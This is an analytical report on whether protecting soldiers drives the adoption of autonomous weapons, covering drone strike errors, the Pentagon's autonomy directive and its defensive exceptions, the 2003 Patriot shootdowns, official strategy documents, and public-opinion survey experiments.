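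The problem seems to have gone beyond one crew. CNA cites a study in which drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. It blames complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and thinks the drones' reputation for precision made forces complacent, so they used inadequate procedures. The figure comes from one period of one war, and the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that crews will make better decisions simply because they are safe.

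### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, drone operators followed such a car around the city for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a place they linked to Islamic State and saw men load it with containers they took for explosives. After the car pulled into a courtyard, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at it.

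The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. The strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and presented his findings that November. He concluded that the operators had believed the car was an imminent threat to the troops at the airport. He found no violation of the law, but he did find confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike and failures of communication. The video showed a child in the area two minutes before the missile was launched, although Said thought a viewer would have to be looking for the child to notice. One of his recommendations was to have a separate team challenge the operators' assumptions.

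The operators had twice as long as the Predator crew over Uruzgan and were in no more danger. But a bomb had just killed 13 of their colleagues, and a car bomb at a crowded airport could have killed many more. In the formula, h was so large that even moderate suspicion could seem enough to justify a strike. A ninth hour of watching would probably not have helped unless someone had used it to look for an innocent explanation.

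### Crews that did wait

Lee describes two cases in which British Reaper crews used their time well. In the first, a crew had used several sources to identify a Taliban fighter and had permission to attack. Just before the launch, the camera operator thought someone else had briefly entered the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing and reminded the others that the rules allowed them to fire. The intelligence coordinator wasn't sure, so the pilot agreed to call off the attack and wait for a better opportunity.

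The second case is a harder test, because soldiers were nearby and believed they were in danger. Before sunrise, a Reaper crew saw a man leave a compound and start digging in an area where insurgents often planted bombs. The soldiers' controller on the ground thought the man was burying a bomb and began arranging permission for a strike. The crew disagreed and kept watching for about an hour. The man was in no hurry, had no lookout, and seemed to be using ordinary farm tools. As the light improved, the crew could tell that he was sowing seed.

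This is what Strawser and Deptula would hope for. The pilot told Lee that colleagues in the operations room could offer second, third and fourth opinions, and that the crew could stop and rewind the video. The pilot thought a crew aboard an aircraft, with less time and a poorer camera, would almost certainly have considered attacking sooner. But Lee heard both stories from the crews, and the Royal Air Force uses footage of the first to train new crews, so the stories may reflect good practice more than normal practice. They show that a crew out of danger can use its time to spare someone, but not how often this happens.

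The farmer's case also shows that a decision is not always urgent when troops are nearby. A buried bomb harms nobody until someone comes near it, so the soldiers could keep their distance while the crew watched. The convoy in Uruzgan and the car in Kabul, however, both seemed to be bringing an attack to the troops. Pressure to act quickly returns when waiting seems to endanger soldiers, but that impression can be wrong, as it was in Uruzgan.

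The other difference is that, in both of Lee's cases, the people with doubts belonged to the crew and could stop or delay the attack. The analysts in Florida could only type messages to the Predator crew, which was free to ignore them.

Armies can also gain time without removing anyone from danger. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made more effort before operations to learn what normal civilian life looked like, and it positioned snipers in advance so that troops in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. CNA reports that these and other changes left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell over time, with no apparent rise in the force's own casualties. But the changes did not always prevent civilian casualties, since they were already under way at the time of the Uruzgan attack.

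Casualty aversion therefore affects a drone crew's time to decide in two opposing ways. Keeping the crew out of danger gives it more time, but giving more weight to any possible threat to troops on the ground can take that time away. Arkin's robot would face a similar problem. It could wait for certainty when only the robot was at risk. But if it were guarding a patrol, somebody would have to decide in advance how much certainty to require before it fired, and a commander who dreads losing soldiers would be tempted to set that threshold low.

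## How do military rules treat weapons that protect soldiers?

When a gun shoots down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, someone has to decide beforehand what it may shoot at and how certain the identification of a target must be. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs those decisions, and it treats some defensive weapons more leniently than other autonomous weapons. Its wording helps show whether the aim of protecting soldiers loosens the rules on human control, or whether the leniency covers only a narrow use that militaries accepted decades ago.

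### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon?

The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Neither version bans any kind of weapon, but the Department of Defense requires a "senior review" of autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the research chief must approve a weapon before formal development. The under secretary, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must approve it again before troops receive it.

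The reviewers must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must also finish its attack within the intended time and area. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. A substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need", but a separate paragraph still requires a legal check.

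Even people who work with such weapons have misunderstood the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's office for defence against drones, said a human had to authorise every engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". Weapons that shoot down drones are among those most likely to qualify for an exception from the review.

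The review seems to have gone unused for at least its first decade. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed one, according to Breaking Defense. *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that before the 2023 revision Michael Horowitz, who had studied which countries buy drones, confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the revision, the Pentagon would not say whether that had changed. In practice, the exceptions have mattered more than the review because they cover the kinds of autonomous weapon that the United States is known to have used.

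### What the exceptions cover

An autonomous weapon does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people), and it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than people can handle. The weapon must defend either an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board, such as a ship.

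These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. The requirements for testing, training and human judgment still apply, and officials have to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. A commander who wants to use it for another purpose needs specific approval.

The 2012 version had a similar exception for bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version extended it to "networked defense", so the weapon no longer has to be at the base or on the ship it defends. A new paragraph also exempts supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

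Force protection doesn't easily explain the second extension, since the vehicle may have nobody aboard. The new paragraph also omits the words "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks". As worded, it places fewer conditions on a weapon that guards an empty boat than on one that guards a ship with 200 sailors. Defending an empty boat can also protect people if the boat is escorting a crewed ship, but the paragraph doesn't require anyone to be nearby.

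Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office behind the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. Lawfare also found it substantively similar to the original. That is fair for the review process but less so for the exceptions. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, agreed that the revision was not radical and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

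The 2023 version makes two other changes to the wording. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops "human", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be unable to choose new targets if it lost its link, for example through jamming. The 2023 version's policies omit this requirement. A drone designed to find its own targets after losing the link would still count as autonomous and need the review, so the Pentagon has replaced a specific design rule with a general approval process.

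### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025, though the department gained "Department of War" as a second name. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That instruction does not mention human judgment, although the memorandum elsewhere accuses America's competitors of caring little for "appropriate human oversight".

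The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. DefenseScoop's detailed reports that autumn on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare do not mention a new version. One may exist, but the 2023 wording is the latest available for comparison.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a Pentagon assurance that a human has always been in the loop. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the directive's exceptions cover weapons whose operator only supervises. CSIS wants the new version of the directive to classify targeting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets by commanding other machines. Software that coordinates a whole fleet would then fall under the same rules as a single drone.

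### Why defence gets different treatment

The main reason is time. Suppose a missile flies 5 metres above the sea toward a warship with a radar mounted 15 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is close:

distance (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√15 + √5) ≈ 25

The missile covers those 25 kilometres in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 29 seconds at 850 metres a second.

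The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, its interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and the radar needs 10 seconds to identify what it is tracking.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time until impact | 83 s | 29 s |
| Time until the missile is 5 km away | 67 s | 24 s |
| Latest launch, allowing 6 s for the interceptor's flight | 61 s | 18 s |
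| Left for a decision after 10 s of tracking | 51 s | 8 s |

If an operator needs five seconds for each missile, one person can approve shots at ten of the slower missiles but only one of the faster ones, so two fast missiles arriving together are enough to saturate the defence. A radar mounted at 30 metres would detect the missile about 32 kilometres away, which adds only eight seconds at the higher speed. A radar on an aircraft could add much more, so networked defence can give people more time to decide as well as let machines fire from further away.

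The operator of the drone above the orchard, by contrast, had time to review the howitzer while the drone was on its way.

Where a weapon is used also matters. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos, then a US Army Ranger platoon leader, authorised fire on the wrong position and two Rangers were wounded. Snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts had all pointed to the same mistaken conclusion. Ramos nevertheless opposes handing such decisions to machines. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. By contrast, an object flying toward a warship just above the waves at 850 metres a second is unlikely to be harmless.

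Defence also changes how much certainty a commander will demand. By the rule of thumb for firing or waiting, a ship's crew that could lose 200 people might fire at an object that otherwise turns out to be a friendly jet with two people aboard once the chance of a missile exceeds

2 ÷ (2 + 200) ≈ 1%

If the object could instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to 59 percent, but a rule written only to protect the ship would not account for that difference.

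### What the machine does and what the crew does

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun used as a warship's last defence against missiles. Its radar detects an approaching missile, its computer calculates whether the missile is a threat, and the system fires and checks whether it has hit. It engages missiles over the last kilometre or two of their approach. A missile at 850 metres a second crosses 1.5 kilometres in less than two seconds, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic. A supervisor can stop the gun once it is firing, but can hardly judge each burst.

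Aegis, the combat system on many larger American warships, works at longer ranges and gives the crew more choices. Before a fight, officers enter rules about which combinations of speed, height and direction count as a threat. In most modes, a person still authorises the launch. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that matches the rules unless someone stops it, so the crew exercises judgment mostly in writing the rules and choosing when to activate them.

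Keeping the decision with people doesn't guarantee a better one. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian fighter descending toward them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that under stress the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

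Patriot, a ground-based missile system, protects troops, bases and cities. Its software tracks and classifies objects and recommends which to attack. In semi-automatic mode, an operator in a control van orders the launch. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator intervenes. Crews normally used semi-automatic mode against aircraft and automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond.

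### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a raid, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers therefore believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

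The mistake had several causes. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not see the wider air traffic. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had learned to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

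A person ordered that launch, but the second fatal shootdown, on 2 April, involved less human choice. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire on its own. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", without intending to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

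Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar, believing that an enemy system had locked on to the plane. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence units, and largely automatic operation in which crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system operated among many friendly aircraft.

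Those conditions make even a small error rate dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose that one sortie in 10,000 looks like a missile to the software:

false alarms ≈ 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

The system would raise 13 alarms, nine for real missiles and about four for friendly aircraft, so nearly a third would be false. An operator who always trusted it would shoot down those friendly aircraft, even though the system is right about friendly aircraft 99.99 percent of the time.

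The type of target would not have put either shootdown outside the directive's exception, because an aircraft is materiel even with a pilot inside. A ban on targeting people directly therefore offers little protection to people whose aircraft the software misidentifies as a missile. Supervision offers more, but only if the supervisor has the information, training and time to disagree with the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, warned that people are poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

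The directive requires testing against jamming, decoys and human error. According to its glossary, the aim is an acceptable risk of unintended attacks, not "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The acceptable level depends on how much a commander fears a missile getting through. In 2003, though, both the machines and the fear of attack endangered the coalition's own personnel, so force protection was also a reason for tighter control.

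### What reasons do governments give?

Most official plans list saving soldiers as one of several reasons for autonomy. If it were the main reason, the plans should put it first.

The US Army's 2017 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems had five aims: to improve awareness of the battlefield, lighten soldiers' loads, make supply more efficient, make movement easier and protect the force. It also called for people to stay in or on the loop. In its 2011 roadmap for uncrewed systems, the Pentagon was more open about its hope of "gradually reducing the degree of human control" over the uncrewed part of the force. One of its arguments for autonomy was the need to reduce staffing.

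The opening paragraph of the June 2026 memorandum states that AI "can help protect our warfighters during peacetime and on the battlefield", as well as spare civilians and keep a technical lead over rivals. "To protect American warfighters", it later says, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This later passage uses soldiers' safety to argue about who controls the software, which has little to do with removing anyone from danger. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts.

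Speed dominates other plans. In January 2026 the department issued three memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. He told troops that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's official mission, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", and it does not mention casualties.

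The cost exchange compares what the attacker and defender each spend. If a $50,000 drone forces the defender to fire a $4 million missile, the defender spends $80 for every dollar the attacker spends. Cheap interceptors would improve that ratio even if no soldier's life were at stake. The budget reflects the new emphasis on quantity. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, created in late 2025, had an initial budget of $225 million, and that the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, or about 240 times as much.

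Saving lives and saving money partly overlap as reasons to buy weapons that protect soldiers. CSIS describes people on the battlefield as "extraordinarily expensive and extremely vulnerable". An army that values trained soldiers because they are scarce and expensive may buy much the same weapons as one that fears a backlash over their deaths.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a rapid shift toward autonomy and AI, mainly to make the forces more accurate and lethal at lower cost. It suggested that crewed vehicles might make up only a fifth of the army's mix, with reusable uncrewed systems and expendable weapons sharing the rest equally. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, quotes two British formulas for human control. A 2024 defence ministry publication requires "appropriate human oversight", while an earlier policy promises meaningful human control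 through "context-appropriate human involvement". A ship's captain could satisfy the second formula by choosing when to switch on an automatic gun. Because the involvement required depends on context, the policy can allow for short warning times at sea without a separate list of exceptions like the American one.

Australia has a small army and a large territory to defend, so numbers matter more to it. Its army's 2018 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems listed protecting the force fourth, after improving soldiers' performance, making better decisions and generating mass (more combat power from few people), and listed efficiency fifth. The Cove calls Australia's diplomatic position permissive in form and notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at UN talks in September 2025.

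Such lists show which reasons officials think will persuade ministers, parliaments and recruits, but not how much each reason influenced a decision. Still, force protection does not seem to be the main reason behind the newest plans. If anything, it has become less prominent as armies have learned from Ukraine how many drones they might need.

### Does force protection relax the rules?

The directive's exception for crewed ships and staffed bases mostly formalises an old practice. Phalanx entered service around 1980, long before the exception existed. The weapon fires only in response to an attack and targets equipment, and a supervisor can switch it off. These limits leave much of the decision to people, even if nobody approves each shot.

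The 2023 extension to uncrewed vehicles relaxes the review, but it protects machines rather than soldiers. It may matter more as fleets of uncrewed boats and vehicles expand, because each one will need defending. A supervisor responsible for many of them would be as short of time as the operator with 20 drones.

Recent efforts against enemy drones show how protecting troops can speed up approval without openly weakening human control. Hegseth issued a directive on counter-drone weapons in October 2026, and a spokesperson said the responsible task force would not tolerate slow procedures while the threat was developing so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version followed in November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes its aim as reforming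 the lengthy process of buying and fielding these weapons. Faster purchasing does not necessarily give a weapon more freedom to choose its targets, but it could still reduce human control if it left less time to find flaws like those Patriot had in 2003.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, argued for caution to protect troops. In a letter to Hegseth about the rewrite, Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American service members if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. In the first of the letter's questions, which his office published, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from killing American troops by mistake. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to write safeguards into the 2027 defence bill.

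Under the existing exceptions, a supervised gun that shoots down shells from the howitzer in the orchard over a staffed base can skip the senior review. A drone that searches the orchard and destroys the howitzer by itself cannot, even though it might save the same soldiers, because it goes out to find a target instead of intercepting an attack. If the rewrite treated that search as defence too, protecting soldiers would start to become a reason to relax the rules for weapons that search for targets.

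## Do voters accept autonomous weapons that spare soldiers?

A government that protected its troops by letting weapons search for targets would need voters to approve, or at least not to mind. Polls give a rough idea of whether they would. Survey experiments give a better one because they randomly assign people to read different facts or wordings, so a large difference between the groups' replies almost certainly comes from what they read.

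The casualty-aversion argument assumes that voters prefer machines to soldiers because machines save soldiers' lives, and that they are willing to give up human control over the machines for the same reason. The evidence for the first assumption is much better than the evidence for the second.

### Do drones make force more popular?

Walsh and Schulzke tested the first assumption on Americans. Participants read a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen from which militants planned to attack American targets. In one version, the United States was about to strike the bases with drones, which put no American personnel at risk. In another, it was sending piloted aircraft, and the militants seemed to have no weapons that could attack them. In a third, American paratroopers would attack on the ground. Participants rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack"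 to "definitely carry out attack". Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and, about a month apart, on 1,202 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Many participants supported the attack whichever version they read. Both samples preferred drones to ground troops, but not to piloted aircraft. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28 percent lower for the ground attack than for the drone strike, after controlling for party, age and other characteristics. In the online sample, they were 35 to 37 percent lower, depending on which characteristics the analysis included.

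Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a change in odds can sound bigger than it is. If half of the people who read about drones had given the strongest support, odds 28 percent lower would mean that

0.72 ÷ (1 + 0.72) ≈ 42%

of those who read about paratroopers did so. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that such a modest difference would decide whether the country goes to war.

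Casualty aversion probably explains the difference. Participants expected more American casualties from the ground attack than from the other two, but their expectations about success and civilian deaths differed little among the three. The drone and aircraft stories mentioned how safe the Americans would be, which may have shaped expectations about American casualties, but a separate experiment without that information produced a similar pattern of support.

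The tie between drones and piloted aircraft suggests that people respond to the danger to soldiers rather than to the type of weapon. American pilots have rarely died in recent wars, so removing them from the cockpit seems to save few lives. The difference is easier to notice when an enemy can shoot down aircraft. In 1995 the American pilot Scott O'Grady spent six days evading capture after he was shot down over Bosnia, and his rescue became a major news story. The loss of a Predator drone there that August attracted much less attention.

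Critics use the term moral hazard for the danger that safer wars will be easier to start. The difference between the drone and paratrooper stories suggests that drones make voters somewhat more willing to support an attack. But most Americans already favour strikes on terrorists who threaten them, so few respondents were left who could change their minds. A humanitarian mission, where voters tolerate fewer losses, would be a better test. A single survey also can't detect slow changes in what people expect. Walsh and Schulzke cite an argument by Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro that each operation with few casualties raises the public's expectations for the next one.

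Support for drones may also fall when people think about civilians. Sarah Kreps found that many polls had inflated support by assuming that drone strikes were legal and effective, according to a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva. Support dropped when the questions left out those assumptions, and dropped further when they allowed for civilian casualties. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans about hypothetical strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Expected civilian deaths influenced support the most. The experiment did not vary American deaths, so it cannot show how people weigh them against civilian deaths.

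Most of this research concerns Americans. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) extended it to 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, whose preferences resembled those of Americans.

### What do people say about autonomy itself?

In 2013 Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines make lethal targeting decisions. As she reported on Duck of Minerva, 55 percent were against it, nearly 40 percent strongly. Another 26 percent were at least somewhat in favour, and 18 percent were not sure. Fifty-three percent supported a campaign to ban such weapons.

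Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. The most common reason for supporting the weapons was protecting troops. In Good Authority, a politics website, she wrote that supporters consistently mentioned American troops or national security, and only a few added concern for foreign civilians. Opponents mostly gave moral reasons, and one wrote that "sometimes in war it is better to lose ground but save one's soul".

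Casualty aversion seems to be why some Americans support autonomous weapons, but those Americans were a minority. Opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and highest among active-duty troops, whose lives the weapons might save. Families of active-duty troops were more supportive than the troops themselves. These results need caution, because a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about half a dozen people on active duty. Still, they don't support the idea that soldiers are asking for such weapons to keep themselves safe.

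Later polls using other questions also found more opposition than support. Ipsos polled 18,795 people for *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and 22 percent favoured the weapons. In the United States, 52 percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour. Israelis were split at 41 percent each, and Indians were in favour by 50 percent to 37.

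Israel and India both face armed enemies nearby, which could make people there more willing to accept autonomous weapons. But Poles, who live next to Russia and Ukraine, opposed them by 62 percent to 22. Comparing countries can't show what people were thinking about, because the countries differ in many other ways.

Fear of falling behind other countries can also raise support for AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. *Adopting AI* (2023) covers older American polling in which support for using AI in warfare rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were developing it. Neither question mentioned saving soldiers, so arms competition may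 persuade voters by itself.

### Does protecting troops win people over?

Michael Horowitz tested Carpenter's result in a 2016 article. When he asked one group a version of her question without any added context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, or read how effective they were compared with the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the public conscience, a standard that some campaigners invoke in treaty talks.

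Carpenter raised three objections. The first was that the descriptions led people toward an answer, so the responses could not show what people already believed. The second was that the descriptions mentioned only possible advantages. Horowitz could equally have described weapons that malfunctioned, killed civilians or made war more likely, which were worries people had volunteered in Carpenter's own survey. The third was that people can go against their moral views for practical reasons while still holding them. For example, more Americans say they would support torture when asked to assume that it would stop a bomb, but they may still object to it morally.

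In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had not tried to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about such weapons, so the way politicians and campaigners present them will shape opinion, and he wanted to know by how much. Asking people to explain their views also has problems, because they may struggle to put moral feelings into words. Someone who dislikes all weapons will object to autonomous ones regardless of who or what selects the targets. He had not described autonomous weapons as worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them without such a description. He expected that adding one would increase opposition and agreed that somebody should test it.

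Carpenter and Horowitz were largely answering different questions. Carpenter asked what people think before anyone tries to persuade them, and Horowitz asked what happens when someone does. The casualty-aversion argument depends on Horowitz's question, since a government that wanted these weapons would surely say that they save soldiers. But its opponents would reply, and Horowitz's participants heard only one side, so his result may overstate how far the promise of saving troops would move opinion in a real debate.

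It is also unclear how many opponents changed their minds. By Carpenter's account, 50 percent of respondents objected after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective, compared with 48 percent of those given no added context. If both figures are right, the extra support in the first group came from people who would otherwise have been unsure.

A more basic problem for the casualty-aversion argument is that remotely operated drones also protect troops. People who read that autonomous weapons protect American troops may compare them with sending infantry, so part of the support that Horowitz measured could have been for using machines, whether or not a person chose the targets. Separating that from support for autonomy requires giving people a choice between remote and autonomous weapons.

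### When both drones keep the troops safe

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between two drones for an attack. A pilot would select the target for one, and a computer program would select it for the other. In the scenario, a multinational force with a UN mandate was fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, and its commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. Participants were told that a drone strike would keep the UN troops out of harm's way but might kill civilians.

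Given no further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Almost everyone chose the remotely operated drone, since the troops were safe either way.

Other groups also read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents in past operations. The researchers report the effects as odds ratios, each of which compares one group with the group before it. Applying these ratios to the 7 percent gives approximate shares for the other groups:

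| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Odds ratio | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not mentioned | – | 7% |
| The same for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote drone | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher for the remote drone | 1.2 | 66% |

The last step is too small to distinguish from chance. In the step before it, a modest advantage in accuracy raised support from a small minority to a majority, even though soldiers were no safer.

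People seem to assume that autonomous drones are less accurate. A separate sample of 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at an average of about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the remotely operated one. Many participants in the main experiment said that a person would be better at recognising civilians. That belief could change if people came to trust the software, either because it had improved or because a government said it had.

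Accuracy explained only part of the resistance. Participants who thought both drones equally risky still tended to prefer the remote one. By the estimates in the table, about a third of people preferred it even when it had a much higher risk of killing civilians by mistake. Some wrote that if a drone was going to kill people, a human should do it.

The experiment comes closer than any other to testing the second assumption, and its result counts against a simple version of it. Voters who want to spare soldiers have no reason to give up human control if remote operation also spares soldiers. The experiment didn't test a case where keeping a person in control would lead to soldiers' deaths, because the story ruled that out.

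### Conviction or calculation?

Whether voters would accept autonomous weapons to spare soldiers depends on why they object to them. People who worry about accuracy could change their minds when the software improves, but those who believe a machine should never decide to kill might refuse even if it saved soldiers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on research by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, who found both kinds of opponent among Americans. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on expected results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians.

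Accuracy matters outside the United States too. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China. The result gives no sign that voters relax their standards against a hostile state, which could kill many more of their soldiers than a terrorist group could. However, the two scenarios may not have made participants think about their own side's losses.

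In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, did not directly involve lethal force. The other three ranged from AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

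That last system was the least popular use in every country, but only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below 4, the middle of the scale. Calling the weapon a defence system may have raised its ratings, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would meet more opposition. An average can also hide a large group who object strongly.

In the survey, the best predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about military force. A belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system, but not overall support. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have AI because they consider it dangerous.

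The survey did not measure casualty aversion, so this list does not include it. Someone can favour a strong military and still want its members to come home, so hawks can be casualty-averse too. But the results show that people have other reasons to accept military AI, which pollsters could easily mistake for a wish to save troops.

Objections in principle can also weaken when human control competes with something else people want. In early 2023, 1,980 Australians took part in an exercise in which they designed two military machines. When asked directly, 54 percent supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets, and 33 percent did not. Participants then had to choose features for the machines, knowing that their budget would cover only about a quarter of the options.

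The first machine was a submarine that cleared mines. By default, it detonated a mine by itself if it was 99 percent sure it had found one. Thirty-one percent of participants kept that setting. Another 61 percent paid for the smallest increase in human control, which required human permission whenever the submarine was less than 99 percent sure. Only 7 percent wanted a person to approve every detonation.

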